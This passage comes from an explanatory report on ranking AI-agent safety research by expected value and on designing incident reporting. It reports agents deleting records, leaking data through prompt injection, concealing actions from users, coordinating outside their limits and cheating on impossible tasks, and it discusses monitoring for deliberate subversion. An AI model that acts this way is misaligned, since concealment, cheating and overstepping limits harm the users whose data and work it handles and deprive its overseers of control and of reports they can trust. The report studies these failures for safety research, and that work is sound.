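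One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect.

The experiments are good evidence about public concern, but they didn't measure research. A person can worry about both present harms and extreme risks at once but can't spend the same month researching both. Strauss and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they show what companies published, not what the same people would otherwise have studied. A better test would track whether individual funders spent less on present harms when they spent more on extreme risks.

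### Calculating the value of a project

The three starting points can be compared in one calculation:

Value = chance of the harm over the period × loss × share of that loss the project would avert ÷ cost

If losses and costs are both in dollars, the result is the loss averted for each dollar spent.

| Term | What it means | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | How likely the harm is during the period if nobody funds the project | Incident rates for common harms; attackers' access and motives for attacks; experiments, precursors and forecasts for harms not yet seen |
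| Loss | The damage if the harm happens | Insurance claims and recovery costs for familiar harms; scenarios for unfamiliar ones |
| Share averted | How much of the loss this project would prevent, beyond what others would do anyway | Trials of defences, adoption rates and the record of similar research |
| Cost | Money, computing and researchers' time | Budgets |

For a harm that happens many times, the expected number of events replaces the chance, and the average loss per event replaces the loss.

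Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor known rules to work from, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single answer would be falsely precise. But a group that refuses to write down its estimates still has to choose projects, and it then relies on estimates nobody can check. The calculation is more useful for finding which disagreements would change the choice of projects than for producing a single answer.

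Incidents mostly inform the first term. One confirmed case proves that a harm is possible, and many cases with known exposure give a rate. Incidents can't establish the chance of a much larger harm that only resembles them, and they don't predict next year's total if use is growing. Kumar and colleagues say that the number of AIR records in a category should not determine how much testing it gets.

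### Correcting for unreported events

Some of the error in incident counts can be corrected. If people report a known fraction of events, dividing the count by that fraction gives an estimate of the true number. The figures below are invented.

| Category | Reported | Chance that an event is reported | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental deletions | 40 | 50% | 80 |
| Data leaks through prompt injection | 15 | 10% | 150 |

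Deletions rank above leaks in the reports, but correcting for underreporting reverses the order. A user notices a missing database, whereas a leak may leave no visible trace. Deletions would rank first again if people reported more than about 19% of leaks (15 ÷ 80), so the ranking depends on a reporting rate that nobody has measured for agents.

It isn't obvious which category people report less. McGregor argues that governments find security incidents easier to collect than other harms, because they have decades of practice with vulnerability reports and meet less political resistance. That would make leaks easier to collect. Legal reporting duties may not correct this imbalance soon. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the European rules according to their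 purpose.

Underreporting changes the ranking of incident categories only if some categories are more underreported than others. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's counts of 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls such figures severe underestimates. If people had reported one event in ten in every category, the true counts would be ten times higher, but the ranking would be the same.

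The correction also fails when nobody has reported anything, because zero divided by any fraction is still zero.

### What can be learned from no events

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 independent runs without causing a certain harm. If the true rate is r per run, the chance of seeing no events in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

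The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0003, or about one event in 3,300 runs. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one event would have been above 95%.

If testing shows only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 runs, a service with ten million runs a year could still have up to 3,000 such events. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without an event. Nobody can do enough testing of this kind to rule out a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

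Running many agents together raises the risk further. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of N independent agents exceeds its limits as 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ, where F is the chance for one agent. If F is 0.0003, the chance is about 26% for 1,000 agents and 95% for 10,000. Agents that share a model or an environment may not be independent, and the chance could then be as low as F or as high as N × F (capped at 100%).

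The runs also have to be independent. If the 10,000 runs repeat ten tasks 1,000 times each, and an agent nearly always does the same thing on the same task, the runs provide evidence about only ten tasks. The upper bound is then about 26% of tasks.

The bound is valid only for the conditions tested. Wang and colleagues calculated upper limits of 11% to 20% (the 3/n rule gives 10% to 20%) for 51 replications in which their five models had caused no harm in 15 to 30 sessions. They then produced the harm in 16 of the 51 by giving agents more turns or changing the setup, for example by restoring details of the real product.

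Past runs are also weaker evidence when models change. If 8,000 of the 10,000 runs used an older model that lacked the ability to cause the harm, only 2,000 are informative, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. A tester who thinks the older runs are half as informative could count them as 4,000, which gives a bound of 0.05%. That discount is a judgement, so the tester should report it with the result. Old incidents can also overstate a risk, because newer models may be safer. On 63 replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models.

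If an agent completed ten thousand runs without an incident before criminals had tools for prompt injection, that record shows that few were trying. It gives little evidence of how often they would succeed. Once an attack becomes profitable, the incident rate can jump without any change in the agent.

### When a few events carry most of the loss

Suppose 999 agent failures cost $1,000 each and one costs $100 million. The average loss is about $101,000. An analyst who samples 100 of these failures at random has a 90% chance of missing the expensive one and estimating the average at $1,000, about 100 times too low. In the other 10% of cases, the estimate will be about $1 million, roughly ten times too high.

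Cyber insurance claims have this uneven pattern, and agent losses may too, but AIR can't show it because it gives each event one record, whatever its size. A group should therefore calculate a project's value with and without the largest known loss. If the project's ranking changes, the ranking depends on that one event. The group can then ask whether a similar event could happen again, and an engineer may be able to answer that better than a statistician.

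### A worked example

This example uses illustrative inputs to compare three projects, each costing $2 million, by the losses they would avert over three years. The first develops safeguards against destructive actions when there is no attacker. The second works on separating instructions from data to prevent prompt injection. The third looks for ways to detect deliberate subversion by a more capable model, such as tampering with its operator's systems or with safety research.

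| Project | Chance of harm | Loss | Share averted | Expected loss averted | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | 100% | $200 million | 5% | $10 million | 5 |
| Prompt injection | 50% | $600 million | 2% | $6 million | 3 |
| Deliberate subversion | 1% | $100 billion | 0.1% | $1 million | 0.5 |

Destructive actions come first here because the harm is certain and the project would avert a fair share of it. Changing the inputs gives these values per dollar:

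| Change | Destructive actions | Prompt injection | Subversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **5** | 3 | 0.5 |
| Share averted for destructive actions is 2.5% | 2.5 | **3** | 0.5 |
| Loss from prompt injection is $1.2 billion | 5 | **6** | 0.5 |
| Chance of subversion is 0.1% | **5** | 3 | 0.05 |
| Chance of subversion is 5% | **5** | 3 | 2.5 |
| Chance of subversion is 5% and share averted is 0.5% | 5 | 3 | **12.5** |

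Prompt injection ranks above destructive actions if its expected loss is above $500 million rather than $300 million, or if the share of losses from destructive actions that research would avert falls below 3%. That share could easily be so low, because companies have their own reasons to separate databases and keep backups, and a research project deserves credit only for losses they would not have prevented anyway.

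Subversion ranks first when the chance of harm from it, multiplied by the share of the loss the project would avert, exceeds one in 10,000. If the project would avert 1% of the loss, subversion ties with destructive actions at a 1% chance of harm. The chance needed for a tie rises to 10% if the project would avert 0.1% of the loss, and to 100% if it would avert 0.01%. Two people who argue over whether the chance is 1% or 5% may therefore be arguing about the wrong number, because both would fund destructive actions first if they agreed that the subversion project would avert 0.1% of the loss.

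The evidence also differs most on the share averted. For destructive actions, Wang and colleagues ran a trial in which a warning after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence. The warning reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. This is encouraging, but the benefit would be smaller in ordinary use because someone has to know about a hazard before writing a warning about it. No comparable trial on real cases exists for subversion. Researchers can test detectors on models trained to misbehave, but they don't know how closely those models resemble the kind they are worried about.

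The size of the loss can also decide the result without any new evidence. If someone values the worst case at $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, subversion scores 50. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people assign extinction an almost unlimited loss, which makes every other consideration irrelevant. A group can avoid this by capping the loss, but it should state that the cap is a moral choice.

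### Testing a speculative threat model

People can use a threat model to predict earlier incidents even if the outcome it describes has never happened. For example, supporters of the subversion threat model might expect agents to first hide forbidden actions, get around safeguards or mislead the people checking them.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such behaviour in ordinary use. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to pursue a goal against its user's wishes, conceal something, or both. Several of the behaviours had previously appeared only in experiments. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but the researchers consider them precursors of more serious scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users didn't intend.

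Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents might explain it, and the study has no exposure data to rule this out. Users also choose which transcripts to post, and some evidence came from screenshots, which are easier to fake than links to a full conversation.

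A precursor supports a threat model only if the precursor would be less likely if the threat model were wrong. Suppose a group thinks there is a 1% chance of serious subversion within three years. It predicts that agents will hide forbidden actions from monitors within the next year, and gives this an 80% chance if serious subversion is coming and an 8% chance otherwise. If the prediction comes true, Bayes' rule raises the 1% to about 9%, and the subversion project's value rises from 0.5 to 4.6, almost as high as the value for destructive actions. If a thorough search finds no such behaviour, the chance of serious subversion falls to about 0.2% and the project's value to 0.1.

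Now suppose the behaviour had a 40% chance of appearing even if no serious subversion were coming, because agents often cut corners to finish a task. Seeing it would raise the estimated chance of serious subversion only from 1% to 2%. Most of the precursors found so far may be of this kind. Bouke reports that a United Nations scientific panel treated the largest incident of 2026 as an early warning of loss of human control. But developers' figures imply that agents were about 47 times as likely to coordinate outside their limits on tasks that were never solved as on tasks that were. This pattern fits agents trying anything to complete an impossible task at least as well as it fits agents with a lasting aim of their own.

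A more useful prediction would distinguish between these explanations. If agents overstep mainly to finish their tasks, they should rarely do so when the task is possible or when they can stop without penalty. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible tasks in which cheating fell from 54% to 9% when the agent was allowed to give up. If a model is deliberately working against its operator, it should sometimes interfere with oversight even when this doesn't help it complete its task. A very capable model might hide such interference, so failing to find it becomes weaker evidence against deliberate opposition as models improve.

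Researchers can also test one step in a longer chain of events. For the Hugging Face incident, Wang and colleagues gave 70 agents a configuration file that listed a shared message board and left half of them without the key they needed. Eleven of those 35 posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents posted. This supports the claim that an available channel and an impossible task can start unplanned coordination. The experiment didn't cover the later attack, which the team couldn't rebuild offline, and none of its agents obtained a key.

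Near misses provide information that a count of harms leaves out. Bouke splits the chance of an agent exceeding its limits into the chance that it tries and the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. Suppose an agent makes 200 forbidden attempts in 10,000 runs and the system blocks them all. The 3/n bound on harm is 0.03%, the same as if the agent had never tried. But if another company uses the agent on a system that blocks only half of such attempts, about 100 runs in 10,000 could end in harm. If the agent had made no attempts in the original runs, the expected number would be at most one or two. These figures assume that the agent behaves the same way on both systems. Bouke cautions that it may not, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its environment allows.

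In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined, the environment let the agent exceed its limits. Public reports therefore include few blocked attempts, although such attempts could be the best early evidence of how a model would behave with weaker controls.

### Dividing a portfolio when the inputs are disputed

A group doesn't have to settle every dispute before it spends money, because the first project on a topic usually achieves more than the fourth. Suppose it has $8 million to split equally among four projects, and each further project on the same topic is worth half as much as the one before. Using the original figures, the best four are two on destructive actions (worth 5 and 2.5) and two on prompt injection (3 and 1.5). Using the last row of the table, the best four are three on subversion (12.5, 6.25 and about 3.1) and one on destructive actions (5). Both sets include a project on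 destructive actions, so only the other $6 million is in dispute.

Some work is useful under several threat models. Suppose a $2 million project on limiting agents' permissions would avert 2% of the loss from destructive actions, 1% from prompt injection and 0.05% from subversion. With the original figures, it is worth 3.75 per dollar. In the table above, it would come first in the second row, third in the last and second in the other four, so it does fairly well whichever inputs are right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such robust policies, which remain helpful or at least harmless if their main assumptions are wrong. Their examples include early warning systems and defences against known risks. The AI Futures Project agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would hold against a much more capable system, so a portfolio of only such work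 would leave out what its members worry about most.

Some formulas for dividing the disputed money reward exaggeration. One such formula minimises the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the funder must split its money between destructive actions, worth 5 per dollar, and subversion, worth either 0.05 or 12.5, and ignores diminishing returns. Under this formula, the funder puts about 60% into subversion. If one adviser raises the upper estimate tenfold to 125 without new evidence, that share rises to 96%.

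A fixed minimum for each position is harder to manipulate. The funder could spend $2 million each on destructive actions, permissions and subversion, and hold back the last $2 million until the advisers have written down what they expect to see within a year. They might agree that the money will go to subversion if agents in ordinary use interfere with oversight in ways that don't help with their task, and to prompt injection if criminals cause a confirmed loss above a stated amount. They should also agree in advance how large a search must be before finding nothing counts as a result, and what to do if both conditions are met.

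## Collecting incident reports that can guide research

A funder who waits for better evidence before committing money needs someone to collect that evidence. Public reports of agent failures tend to describe the damage but omit circumstances such as the agent's permissions, which makes the failures hard to reproduce.

### What a report should contain

A report is most useful to researchers if it answers seven questions:

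1. What did someone ask the agent to do? The original wording matters, because vague instructions and disobeyed ones call for different research.
2. What permissions did the agent have?
3. What triggered the failure? It could be an attacker's text, a faulty setup or an ordinary misreading.
4. What did the agent do, according to the logs? The agent's own explanation belongs in a separate field, since Anthropic had to revise conclusions that relied on such explanations.
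5. Which controls held, and which failed? A control that held may be the only trace of a near miss.
6. What was the consequence, and for whom?
7. How much similar use went well? This gives the exposure.

Here is a short report on an invented event at a company that manages rented flats:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and system | 14 October 2026; scheduling agent (model name and version given) |
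| Task | "Merge duplicate repair requests from the past month" |
| Permissions | Read, merge and close requests, but not delete them |
| Trigger | No attacker. A software update had removed flat numbers, so requests from different flats looked identical |
| Action | Closed 122 genuine requests as duplicates, then tried to delete them |
| Controls | The block on deletion held. The approval step for bulk changes failed, because staff had switched it off for overnight jobs |
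| Consequence | Nine households waited up to two extra days for heating repairs. Staff spent 14 hours restoring requests |
| Similar use | 1,840 runs of this task since June. Staff checked 200 of the others and found no wrongful closures |
| Reported by | The operator, after a tenant complained 31 hours later |

The event is a no-adversary failure with realised harm, but it also contains a near miss, because the agent tried to destroy the records. A journalist would probably write about the heating and never learn of that attempt. A researcher could rebuild the case, restore the flat numbers in a control version, and test whether agents ask before closing so many requests.

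The true failure rate is also uncertain. One known failure in 1,840 runs is a rate of about 0.05%, but staff checked only 200 of the other runs. By the 3/n rule, up to 1.5% of runs could have failed without anyone noticing. Checking more of the old logs would narrow that range.

### Aviation reports and near misses

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use a report to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of reporting in nine US industries.

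Near misses matter because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody. If the same share of agent accidents were harmless, AIR's 87 harmful accidents would have come with about 400 harmless ones instead of five. Agents may fail differently from hospitals, but a gap this large suggests the public record omits most near misses.

However, ASRS reports can't give rates, because pilots choose whether to report and nobody knows what share of events they leave out. If reports of runway mix-ups rise by a fifth, there may be more mix-ups, more flights or more pilots willing to report. Analysts can estimate rates better when they know how complete the reports are. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA, through a main reporting system and at least ten others, so that count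 needs little correction.

Copying the ASRS may not work for AI. The US rail regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already hold back technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

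### Breach notification and medical reports

By 2022, all 50 US states required businesses to tell people when a security breach had exposed their personal information, so these notices don't depend on goodwill. But the laws cover only the kinds of data they name. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) notes that California has amended its law several times to add new kinds, such as biometric identifiers. An agent that deleted a database without exposing personal data would not trigger a notice.

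Companies also exploit gaps in the wording of reporting rules. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. A rule for agents could have a similar gap if, for example, it exempted actions the user had approved, because companies could then ask users to approve everything at the start.

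Gailmard and colleagues recommend an incident reporting system modelled on the one used in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report serious adverse events, and doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. For AI, developers would have to report any severe event on a short list, while users and other companies could report lesser ones. The case for this approach is that dangers often appear only after release, when developers know far more about them than regulators do. Because reports describe actual events, regulators would also depend less on a company's own assessment of its risks.

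The list of events that must be reported would be short at first because a broad one could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. That is sensible for a regulator, but researchers would have to rely on voluntary reports of near misses, and there may not be many. In one analysis of the FDA's central database, about 90% of the reports came from device manufacturers that were legally required to submit them.

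Like ASRS reports, medical reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because they don't show how many people took a drug safely. For vaccines, the US also has the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health records from participating medical organisations, so analysts can count the people who had a vaccine and stayed well. An equivalent for agents would be a random sample of ordinary sessions from several operators, with private details removed. It would need far fewer participants than a national reporting system and would supply the exposure data that AIR lacks.

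### What company filings and the press each miss

Hajizada and Moore's *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting* compares the cyber attacks reported in US companies' annual filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission with those in Hackmageddon, a volunteer-run list drawn largely from news reports. The list included 110 attacks on publicly traded companies from 2017 to 2022. The companies mentioned only 46 of them (42%) in their filings.

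The press missed even more. In a random sample of 1,300 companies, filings disclosed 20 attacks, and only five of those were on the press list:

| Attacks on the sampled companies | On the press list | Not on the press list |
|---|---|---|
| In the company's filings | 5 | 15 |
| Not in the company's filings | 6 | Unknown |

The overlap gives a rough estimate of the unknown number. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked. The press list included a quarter of the attacks in the filings. If it also included a quarter of all attacks, its 11 attacks imply a total of 44. The two sources together found 26, so about 18 would be in neither.

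This method assumes that being in one source doesn't make an attack more likely to be in the other. That is doubtful, since 59% of ransomware cases were in both, probably because they are hard to hide. When the same conspicuous attacks appear in both sources, the estimate is too low. The estimate also rests on an overlap of only five attacks.

Some of the gaps may be attacks that companies didn't have to report. The SEC's guidance called for disclosure of attacks that were significant to the company, and companies judged for themselves what counted. The rule for patient data was more specific, and it seems to have worked better. Hajizada and Moore found 15 breaches of patient data that publicly traded companies had reported to the US health department, and they found none in the filings or the press that was missing from the department's records. Fifteen cases are few, but they support defining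 a reportable agent incident by facts, such as deleted records, instead of by whether the company considers it important.

A researcher could use the same method for agents, with AIR as one list and reports to a regulator as the other. Both lists would need individual records detailed enough for the researcher to recognise the same event in each.

### Seven choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The last column of the table below applies them to a system meant to guide research on agents.

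| Choice | Options | Suited to research on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims or others; regulators or other bodies | Operators and users as well as developers, reporting to a body that can't fine them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security, with separate labels |
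| How far the risk developed | Flaw, exposed flaw, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for severe harm, voluntary for the rest |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that someone can ask follow-up questions |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing individual records without names |

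Mandatory reports usually go to a regulator that can punish companies, but people report near misses more freely to a body that can't. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare, and suggest that achieving both may require two systems. A research group would then have to combine data from the two systems and check for events reported to both.

McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents and add other kinds later. Until then, official data would include prompt injection but omit accidents, so anyone using it to compare the two would get the wrong answer. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of terms, including accidents, and create a path to federal reporting.

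### Legal duties in December 2026

Few of the existing duties to report AI incidents were designed with researchers in mind:

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline | Access for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for many systems built on the provider's own model | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish reports |
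| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers | Serious incidents and possible remedies | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
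| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours | No reports before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The first EU duty has almost no practical effect yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the reporting article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

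The second EU duty already applies to the companies behind the most capable models. The European Commission published a reporting template for them in November 2025, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some incidents that laboratories disclosed in 2026 happened during tests, so companies may disagree about which of them the law covers. Authorities must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports they receive.

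California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to the National Law Review, it includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or a loss of control that results in death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The Replit deletion would not qualify. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents either. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that omission a mistake.

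Even a qualifying report may contain little that researchers can use. The state's form is only required to ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the legal text on Counsel Stack. It doesn't have to ask about permissions, controls or exposure. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Researchers won't be able to use that summary to match individual reports with AIR's records, so they can't use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both have missed.

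*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York will require faster reports than California. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models. None of these state laws requires an ordinary company that uses an agent, such as the one managing flats, to report anything. Researchers will therefore still learn about accidents at such companies mainly from voluntary reports and the press.

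### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators may see what these official reports leave out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't block their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

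OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company reached agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

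Evaluators with this kind of access could publish how often a system blocked an agent's forbidden action and how many runs someone searched to find each incident. The public record almost never contains either figure. The limits on publication matter most for the second, because readers can't calculate a rate if a company keeps its number of runs confidential. A long delay would also make a finding less useful, because the company may have replaced the model by then.

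If the agreed scope covered only coding agents, a report with no findings gives no information about agents that handle email. Evaluators should therefore state what they searched and what kind of information the company removed. Because they work inside developers, they are also unlikely to see failures caused by a customer's own permissions or faulty data.

### A review routine for a research group

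Without a routine, members of a research group may give too much weight to whichever incident they read about last. The group can avoid this by keeping two records. The first is an incident log with the seven answers for each event, the dates it happened and became public, and who reported it. Members should write "unknown" for missing answers so they can see how much of their evidence is incomplete.

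The second record has a page for each project. Each page gives the threat model, a range for each input to the value calculation, and the source of each range. It also includes at least one dated prediction and a finding that would end the project. The group should keep the pages for projects it rejected so it can later check whether it was wrong to reject them.

A reasonable schedule is to update the log every month, check the inputs and predictions every three months, and reopen the whole portfolio once a year. Models change too quickly for a yearly check alone, but a group that reassigns people every quarter will finish very little. Between yearly reviews, it should change a project only when it sees a finding it has agreed on in advance, such as these:

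| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| First confirmed harm from a speculative threat model | Estimate its chance and loss again within a month |
| A rate with known exposure moves outside the project's range | Recalculate the value, and move money if the ranking changes |
| A control that the group considered reliable fails at two unrelated operators | Stop treating the problem as solved |
| Most operators adopt a remedy that works | Lower the share of the loss that more research would avert, and consider ending the project |
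| A prediction fails after a search of the agreed size | Lower the chance of the harm |
| Another demonstration of a known flaw | Log it and change nothing |

A rise in the number of incidents isn't on this list, because small counts often jump by chance. If a category averages four incidents a quarter, it will have eight or more in about 5% of quarters even when nothing has changed. A group that follows ten such categories has about a 41% chance each quarter of seeing at least one reach double its average or more. New laws can also raise the numbers. New York's reports begin in January 2027, so an increase that spring may only show that companies have started to comply.

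A research group can check whether it is reacting too much to headlines by listing its changes of direction over the past two years beside the dates of well-known incidents. It has a problem if it made most of the changes within a few weeks of a news story and gave little other reason for them. Another bad sign is a series of projects abandoned before they produced results.

Ignoring contrary evidence is harder to notice from inside a group. A group may be doing it if several predictions have failed but no project has ended, or if its estimates of a danger only go up. Members may also count attacks as proof of a threat and the absence of attacks as proof that attackers are hiding. Attackers sometimes are hiding, as may be the case with processor side channels, but a group that relies on this explanation should fund a test of the monitoring.

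At each yearly review, one member of the group can argue for ending each project, with a different member taking that role the next year. The group can also ask an outsider with no stake in the projects to label 20 incidents from the log without seeing the original labels. If the two sets of labels differ on whether an attacker was involved or whether anyone was harmed, the group should fix its definitions before moving any money.
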